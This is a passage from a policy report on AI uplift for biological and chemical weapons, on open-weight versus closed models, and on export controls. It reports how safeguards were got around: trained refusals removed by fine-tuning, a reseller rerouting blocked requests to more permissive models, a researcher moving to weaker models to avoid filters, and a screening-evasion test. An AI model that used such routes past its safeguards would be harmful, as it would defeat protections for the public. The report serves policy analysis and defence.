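A similar gap appears in tasks that involve no manual work, so manual skill cannot be the whole explanation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models alone identified medical conditions in 94.9 per cent of written scenarios. Members of the public using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group. Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often outscored the novices using them.

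Much of the difficulty seems to lie in how novices converse with the model. Specialists write the questions in a virology test and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to include, or may not recognise when a confident answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can examine images. People who used AI more were not more successful at growing cells.

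The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the trial using participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a task that began with a design decision made entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, lack of practical skill appeared to be the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them completed the task.

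The notebooks showed that many people had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a design and a method that could have worked. If those 29 are the right comparison, the success rate at the practical stage was about 41 per cent, not 21 per cent. They may have been the more careful participants, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that errors in the models' advice, as well as inexperience with laboratory work, held people back.

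The reanalysis's most important finding for current policy is that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models were also much worse than the 2026 models at handling badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. A repeat of the trial today could well find a larger effect, but how much larger is unknown because the reanalysis checked the quality of advice and did not test people in a laboratory again.

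### Evidence on the models of late 2026

Most evidence on newer models comes from their developers, and much of it concerns people with scientific training. In April 2026, Anthropic described two biological uplift trials it had run on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

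Anthropic's policy distinguishes two levels of danger, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. CB-1 is much closer to the American concern about non-experts, although a science graduate knows more than many people who could be called non-experts.

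Anthropic treats its best models as having reached CB-1 but does not claim to have shown that they have. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, it wrote that this was difficult to say "with full confidence". In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but it called this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

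The tests of Mythos 5.1 show why the lower level is so hard to assess. Specialists said the model was very strong at high-level planning and at reviewing scientific literature. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave its help a median score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The company also had some of its fellows with scientific backgrounds try to design a dangerous agent. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory work.

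Testers found that the model gave optimistic plans and played down obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew the subject caught errors that others missed and built on. The same weakness appeared in the 2025 trial, although this model is much stronger, and it is a reason to think novices still get less from AI than experts do.

More general training may be enough to overcome it. In another exercise, teams of biologists, each including a specialist in using language models, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of other biologists, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise had only five teams, so the result is suggestive at most.

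*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for the version that Anthropic released in November. In a demanding exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2.

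These exercises measure how much models help with research plans, mostly among trained people and without a laboratory. They show that the models have kept improving, but they do not replace a trial with beginners. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by someone who has long worked in and around biodefence, spends much of its length on how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

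Known cases of possible misuse also suggest a risk from trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which users' research could have supported weapons development. All five involved scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). The users' intentions are hard to establish because the same work may be legitimate, and five cases from one company are little evidence of how often novices attempt misuse. But they do suggest that a policy focused only on non-experts could miss the people best able to use a model's help.

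### Why developers tightened safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model. The company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), though it had not shown that it did. This reverses the burden of proof in NTIA's study, in which the agency asked for significant evidence of risk before the government limited open weights.

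One reason for caution is that trials are slow. Active Site's participants started work in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the participants were still in the laboratory. If a developer waited for a conclusive trial of each model, it would usually have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

Quicker tests cannot settle the question either. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the level that Anthropic considers notable on the virology test and two longer tasks. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, it met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic intends to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically. The results neither established nor ruled out danger, and the possible harm was catastrophic.

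Anthropic's protections for Mythos 5.1 included real-time filters on conversations, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. A provider can also loosen safeguards that are too strict. When the filters on the public Fable 5 model blocked too much ordinary science, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

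The blocks hinder useful research. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that stopped all work on toxins would stop research of that kind. The company also said the restrictions were partly a response to sophisticated attackers, including states, who can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Its precautions are therefore weak evidence about whether AI models help novices.

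It is also unclear what result would change Anthropic's assessment. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher scores would have shown that it had. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. A vague threshold matters more for a government than for a developer, because a developer can act on suspicion, while a government that wants to restrict publication has to justify itself to the people it restricts.

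### The thin evidence on chemical weapons

Almost everything above concerns biology. The contents page of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten sets of biological results, while the sections on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks fit on one page. For Mythos 5.1, every automated test was biological, and the chemical evidence consisted of ratings by three chemistry experts. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it 0, meaning that it provided no useful information beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

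The median means little because there were only three raters and their ratings differed widely. The raters may have explored different scenarios or had different prior knowledge, and it would take a larger panel to find out. There appears to be no randomised trial of novices doing chemical laboratory work.

The best-known chemical result comes from a drug-discovery model, a different kind of AI. Researchers reversed the model's aim to seek toxicity, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, as MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition recounted in September 2026. The molecules existed only as computer designs. A novice would still have had to work out which were possible to make, obtain the ingredients and make them without being killed. According to the same article, many scientists consider existing controls sufficient.

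Biological results are a poor substitute for the missing chemical ones. A pathogen reproduces, so a small amount may start an outbreak, whereas a chemical attack generally needs more material to harm more people. Quantity, supply and delivery may therefore limit a chemical attacker more than knowledge does. But many people learn practical chemistry at school or work, and a model might help them more than it helps a beginner grow cells. Combined labels such as "CBRN" or "chemical and biological" can make chemical risks look better tested than they are.

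### Whether belief in AI's help is itself a danger

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 essay by Nathan Paxton, argues that, among states, AI could raise the risk of biological weapons even if it gave no useful help. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that leaders act more on their perceptions of a rival than on objective facts, and usually assume the worst.

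American politicians and executives often say that AI may bring unprecedented power and that China must not have it. Chinese leaders could take this as a threat and reconsider what the United States intends, including with biological weapons. Defensive preparations on one side would then look aggressive to the other, which is known as the security dilemma. Paxton presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that either government has changed its biological policy because of AI. Biological weapons are also slow and unpredictable, so a state that feared its rival's AI might well choose another response.

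The argument can also apply to individuals, though Paxton doesn't extend it to them. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and 1 per cent succeed. If exaggerated reports about AI persuaded another 100 to try, the expected number of successes would rise from one to two, although no one's chances had improved. Some of the extra attempts might be clumsy and easy for police to detect, but others could injure people even if they didn't work as planned.

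There is a little evidence that people overestimate how much AI would help them. During Active Site's trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those using it came to think it less helpful. If potential attackers make the same mistake, public demonstrations of a chatbot answering an alarming question could encourage them to attempt an attack even though the chatbot can't give them enough help to succeed. Officials and companies still have to warn the public about dangerous models, but they can report people's failures in the lab as prominently as models' high scores on virology tests.

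## What publishing the weights adds to the risk

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on what earlier open models can do, and on how much dangerous help closed models give despite their safeguards. Researchers have measured both fairly well for hacking. In biology, much of the published testing of open models measures whether they refuse harmful requests, and very little testing has been published on chemistry.

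### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against earlier closed models.

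Testers gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In a longer test, the models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged behind closed ones by six to ten months.

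Estimates of general ability vary more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the general lag has been about four months since January 2026, though *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a weekly round-up of science news, cautions that the estimate uses a generous definition of catching up.

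| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, two Chinese models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, best open models in 2026 | Overall | About 4 months |
| Raschka, best open models in late 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |

The lag also changes when closed models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI's estimate of the lag matched open models with closed ones from before those jumps, and AISI warned that the estimate did not predict how soon open models would make similar jumps. Kimi K3 had not done so by July. NIST reported that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models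 reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts.

### Why a lag in hacking does not transfer to biology

There appears to be no published estimate of the lag in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions a gap of around four months, but the accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's general index as the source of that figure. SecureBio also maintains an index of biological abilities, built by the same method as Epoch's. This index could be used to estimate the lag in biology, but SecureBio did not give an estimate when it introduced the index.

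UK AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other abilities. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap can vary by subject.

| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
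| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matched the closed models on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, but its scores for building attacks were only about a third to a little over half of theirs. The science scores were close partly because the test was easy. Every model scored above 90 per cent, so the test cannot separate the best from the rest. Its questions are also multiple-choice, which makes them a poor measure of how well a model can advise someone in a laboratory.

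Open models' lag behind proprietary ones could be shorter or longer in biology than in hacking. Developers everywhere can train on published papers, so open models may catch up quickly in written knowledge. They may catch up more slowly in diagnosing failed experiments from photographs, which depends on how well a model handles images, and in tasks that require private biological data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* predicts that data shortages will widen the gap between open and proprietary biological AI.

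The difference matters because closed models have already outscored human experts on some tests. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent on its virology test, more than any expert who had taken it. If the general lags of four to eight months applied to virology, open models would have reached that score between August and December 2026. If open models improve faster at virology than at hacking, they might have reached it sooner.

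### How long trained-in safeguards last

The tests on Llama 2 and Zhipu's model showed that people with the weights can remove most of a model's trained refusals for far less than it costs to equip a laboratory. CAISI therefore treats the results of its refusal tests as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse an open model.

Refusals still matter when people use a model without modifying it. To measure refusals in biology, SecureBio had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 questions, then tested 52 open and closed models on them. The specialists thought models should refuse to answer 249 of the questions for anyone and another 149 for the general public, though verified researchers might need those answers. The other 144 questions were harmless, though some were close to dangerous subjects.

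The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous questions, while the best open model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered almost all the harmless questions, and even the most restrictive answered 75 per cent, so strong safeguards did not have to block much ordinary science.

Closed models' safeguards also changed in the three months when SecureBio was finishing its paper. Google added refusals to the service that runs Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model refused almost 30 per cent more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became more permissive.

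SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if permissive open models that are equally capable are freely available. This follows only if the open models' answers are as useful as the closed models' answers. The test so far measures whether a model refuses. SecureBio plans to add measures of answer quality and resistance to deliberate workarounds, as well as chemical, radiological and nuclear questions.

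### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

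Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model could meaningfully help people who have basic training create a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach that level either.

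OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open models. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might slightly raise the biological capabilities of open models but would not raise them substantially. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

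This method suits open weights much better than counting refusals, because it measures what a model can do after an attacker has removed its refusals. But the results are only partly reassuring. The comparison model, o3, had outscored most expert virologists, so a model could do worse than o3 and still provide a great deal of knowledge. OpenAI used benchmarks and did not test whether the model helped novices do more in a laboratory. Attackers will also keep the weights, and may find better training methods for them in later years.

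Other developers are not required to repeat OpenAI's work. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less knowledge to recover. TC260 recommends this, and there is now some evidence that it works. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and automatically filtered text relevant to biological threats out of some of the training data. They tested the models on related but less sensitive biology, because a public test of dangerous knowledge would itself be a risk.

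When the models had to complete a statement without seeing a list of answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge. In the same study, circuit breaking, a method of training a finished model to disrupt its own dangerous answers, did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on completing statements.

Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By the researchers' measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant as safeguards that developers add after the main training.

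However, filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous documents that a user or a search tool supplies. The models in the experiment were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and a well-funded group could train on more than 300 million tokens.

Filtering is therefore most useful against novices, the group that worried American officials in 2023. They are unlikely to assemble a large specialist dataset and retrain a model on it. A state laboratory could do so, but it has its own experts and needs the model less.

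### What tests of Chinese models cover

Several published government evaluations cover Chinese open models, but they leave large gaps on chemical and biological weapons. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 goes furthest on biology. The agency downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models but many more than American ones, and its answers were more detailed than those of the American models.

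CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so its results do not distinguish detailed mistakes from useful advice. It also did not test a copy of the model with the trained refusals removed. Its biological results therefore show how readily the published model discusses sensitive subjects, but not how much an altered copy would help someone.

The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 covered only cyber ability. CAISI reported that its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also measured software engineering and political censorship. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, compared performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST.

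Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation that assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, also runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers and treats biological and chemical risks as separate domains, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. In August, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both could be true if models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards.

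| Evaluation | Chemical and biological coverage | Cyber coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Refusals and detail in biology; general science questions | Ability and refusals |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | None | Ability |
| NIST, Kimi K3 | None | Ability and whether safeguards intervened |
| SecureBio, 52 models | Refusals in biology | None |
| Concordia AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability and safeguards in both subjects | Ability and safeguards |

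Concordia AI's tests are still benchmarks, and there is no comparable government result to check them against. Chemistry has the weakest coverage, and an essay in TIME argues that it needs tests of its own.

Developers have not filled these gaps. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral an F for risk assessment, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+. Five months later, DeepSeek announced its policy of testing models before release. NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, may lead to a common method.

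### Specialised biological models

Biological design tools need different tests and safeguards from language models because most of them do not give advice. A user might enter the structure of a protein and receive sequences that could fold into it. The input usually contains no malicious question for the tool to refuse, and the user needs to know enough biology to choose the input and judge the output. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation for the research organisation RAND Europe, describes these tools as a different threat surface from language models.

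Many of the riskiest biological AI tools are already public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 per cent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those are fully open, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools is both open and high-risk. In a wider survey of 375 tools, only 3 per cent had any safeguards. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned system for tracking new tools and notes that no global body does this now.

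Data filtering looks less reliable for models trained on biological sequences than for chatbots. Wei et al. (2025) developed a set of tests called BioRiskEval to see whether filtering keeps dangerous abilities out of these models, and found that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. Consistent with this, someone had retrained the model Evo on viral data within a month of its release. Viral sequences are available in public databases, and what a model learns from other organisms may carry over to viruses.

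Novices have had little use for such tools because they are hard to operate, but language models could change this. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on nine tasks in a protein-design project and found that it understood the tools well but often refused to carry out the work.

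With a closed agent, those refusals can still protect against misuse of an open design tool, but an open agent with its refusals removed would not provide that protection. Publishing a stronger general-purpose model could therefore increase the risk from biological tools that researchers published years earlier. Testing either model alone would not detect the increase.

Providers can protect new tools by offering them through a website, where they can check who the users are and keep the weights private. NTI found that a growing number of companies do this. Others, such as Isomorphic Labs, give outsiders no access to their latest models. That may prevent some misuse, but NTI points out that it also makes it harder for governments to know what the models can do.

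### Defensive research and outside scrutiny

Open models also help people defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source software for flaws with one of its GLM models, but it conceded that it could not control how people altered or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

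A biologist could face the same problem as Hugging Face if a closed model refused to discuss a pathogen during an outbreak. SecureBio's results suggest that models rarely refuse harmless questions, and that mistaken refusals cluster near the boundary with dangerous work. But researchers who develop vaccines or study toxins often work near that boundary, so they would benefit from open models more than most scientists, unless closed providers gave them special access.

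Published weights also allow outsiders to check a developer's statements. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, and other laboratories can repeat its tests on the same weights. A provider can change a closed model between tests, as SecureBio saw. Some safety research, including work on how models behave when someone tampers with them, requires the weights.

Not all of these benefits require the newest model. Researchers developing filtering methods, for example, used a small one. Defenders responding to an attack have a greater need for models nearly as capable as the attackers'. The argument for openness is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, where defences take much longer to build.

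### Who can run the largest models

Hardware limits who can run the best open models privately. CAISI used Nvidia data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Even Moonshot lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for Kimi K3, so it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after introducing the model, according to Scientific American.

A person without such hardware can pay someone else to run the model. UK AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of work on its simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models it used. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that many tokens would cover 100,000 exchanges, far more than one person would need for laboratory advice.

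Those prices are for the original model on the developer's own service, where the developer can see requests and apply filters. Someone who wanted an altered copy would have to rent computers or find a company willing to host it, which costs more, leaves payment records and involves a business that could notice misuse. This is a real obstacle for an isolated novice, but it shrinks as smaller models become more capable, and it hardly exists for most biological design tools.

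### Misuse of closed models

If people can get dangerous help from closed models, publishing the weights adds less risk. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail, based on the five biological cases the company disclosed in September.

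In one case, a platform that resold access to AI models served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant proposal for work that could make a virus spread more easily. The operator then changed the platform's software to send such requests to more permissive models from other providers. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

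In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on avian influenza. The filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thought gave only limited help. The filters blocked little of the work in two cases involving toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists intended harm.

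The cases give some support to both sides. Trained people got useful help from closed models, so an open model would add less for them than a comparison with the internet alone suggests. But Anthropic could detect the work, warn other companies and push one researcher towards weaker models. If an equally capable open model had been available, that researcher could have used it without restrictions. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that its controls work, though it also reported where they failed.

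Anthropic's monitoring covered only its own service. In a separate case involving electronic warfare, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's account but had no way to switch off the other model.

### What makes the marginal risk large or small

In the invented example of 1,000 untrained people attempting a dangerous task, publishing the weights raised the number who succeeded from 14 to 17. Each row below changes one assumption to show how these factors interact.

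| Change to the example | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| Closed models give away much less dangerous help | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| A slightly weaker open model is already public | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Only a third of those it would help can run the new model | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| The developer has removed most of the dangerous knowledge | 14 | 14 | 0 |
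| The new model is far more capable | 14 | 25 | 11 |

Better safeguards on closed models prevent three successes before the open model's release but none after it, because everyone who would have relied on a closed model can use the open one. An open release can therefore undo more protection as those safeguards improve. SecureBio's results suggest that the gap in refusals between open and closed models is already wide in biology.

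A typical new Chinese release is probably fairly similar to open models that are already public. It may improve on them only slightly, so withholding it would achieve little. The exception would be the first open model to match a large jump in biological ability that closed models had already made, especially if its developer had not filtered the training data.

All these cases assume that unrestricted help from a model makes novices more likely to succeed, but the 2025 laboratory trial did not settle whether it does. None of the other factors matters much for novices if the true effect is close to zero. If the effect is large, the most useful test would be to remove a new model's refusals before release and compare its help with the help available from existing open models and from closed models with their safeguards on. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss in 2025. No government has published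 such a test of a Chinese open model for biology or chemistry.

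## Whether restrictions can work, alone or jointly

Before a developer publishes a model, a government can keep the weights private with an order to one company. Afterwards it can only restrict what cloud companies run, fine businesses, prosecute users and tell hosting sites to delete files. If 5,000 people download a model on its first day and the government has the file removed the next morning, later visitors can't download it from that site, but any of the 5,000 can post it somewhere else. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the code.

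Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places that many users or developers have to pass through. For open weights, the plausible chokepoints are developers before they upload the weights, suppliers of advanced chips, hosting sites and cloud companies. American law reaches some of these much better than others.

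### Export controls

The main legal obstacle to restricting open weights is the exclusion for published material in the Export Administration Regulations. Posting weights for everyone creates the risk, but it also takes the weights outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exclusion with the exemption for "informational materials" in sanctions law, and traces both to the constitutional value of free access to information.

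BIS has more power before a developer uploads the weights. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department used one against Anthropic in June 2026. The legal grounds were doubtful because Anthropic's foreign customers received answers from the models but never the models themselves, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The law applies more clearly to sending weights, because whoever receives the file has the technology. BIS could probably stop an American developer from sending unpublished weights to one foreign company, but the exclusion for published technology might still let the developer publish them worldwide.

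The government could amend the exclusion, which already has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine can use to make gun parts. BIS could add another for models that exceed a threshold for biological or chemical risk, if it had such a threshold.

An amendment would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it is published. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. In other licensing cases, courts have asked for short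 deadlines, clear criteria and quick judicial review. A check before publication would work best against dangerous weights, but it would also need the most careful legal design.

Even a valid export control would miss many of the people biosecurity specialists worry about. It would not apply to an American who used a model at home, or to a Chinese company that published its own weights. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) points out that export controls on software and data have worked much less well than controls on physical goods. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, finds that how multilateral export standards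 apply to AI models is open to interpretation. Other countries may therefore not apply the same rules.

Export rules can interfere with safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. The "deemed exports" rule, for example, treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, so a developer might need a licence before a foreign virologist could test its model on controlled subjects.

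Chip controls are the only American tool that can affect a Chinese model before its developer publishes it. Anthropic has proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for powerful models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) replies that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. According to an essay in Just Security, export controls can gain time but probably can no longer determine who leads in AI. The extra time is useful if the government uses it to improve defences. But chip controls slow all Chinese AI development, including harmless models, and have little effect on biological design tools small enough to train on a few chips.

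### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model and American cloud companies to stop running it. This would stop people who want a model they can use immediately and make altered versions harder to find, but people could still get the model through BitTorrent or a foreign site.

China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies developed many of the models that people download from it. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper cite this in The Wire China as evidence that models keep spreading even where governments restrict a platform. The block was not meant to stop Chinese companies from publishing abroad, so it is only a partial test of what a determined government could do. It shows that a country can block its own users' access to a platform without affecting the supply of models to everyone else.

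Cloud companies are a better chokepoint for the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines. But a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. Restrictions on cloud companies would become less effective as small models improved, and would miss most biological design tools from the start.

A cloud company also has to know what its customer is doing, but it can't tell which model is running on rented chips without looking inside the customer's machines. After the 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The proposal never took effect, and it lost its basis when President Trump repealed the order. It would have been more useful against a foreign company training a new model than against a novice, who would use far less computing power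 and might be American.

It is also uncertain whether export law covers foreigners who use a model on an American server. An essay in Lawfare calls this far from clear, but suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if BIS can regulate remote access under its existing powers, it could extend its authority to many activities that export controls have never covered. An Anthropic customer sued over the June directive, partly because it had employees in Canada. Commerce ended the directive a week later, so the courts may not settle the question soon.

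Bills in Congress would give BIS clearer powers. According to American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to use over a network, and the ENFORCE Act would let BIS require licences for exporting AI systems. The think tank does not mention published weights in describing either bill. If the exclusion for published material stayed as it is, a foreigner could probably still run a public model on an American cloud.

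### Market access and government purchasing

The safety condition that MacCarthy proposes for foreign models would have more influence on developers that earn money in the United States than on those that don't. Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their own models and want American customers, so they might accept a test to keep their American income.

The US government may already have a legal basis for restricting Chinese models. Executive Order 13873 of 2019 lets it restrict foreign information technology that threatens national security. Harvard Law Review calls the order a poor justification for the Anthropic directive because the order covers imports, which makes it better suited to Chinese models entering the United States. However, the order rests on a sanctions law that exempts informational materials, and a developer could argue that published weights qualify.

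Purchasing rules are legally simpler, because the government can decide what it buys. The House investigation's proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contracts could protect agencies from hidden flaws. It might also lead contractors to choose tested models for all their work, which would give developers a reason to test their models.

| Tool | What it could stop | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
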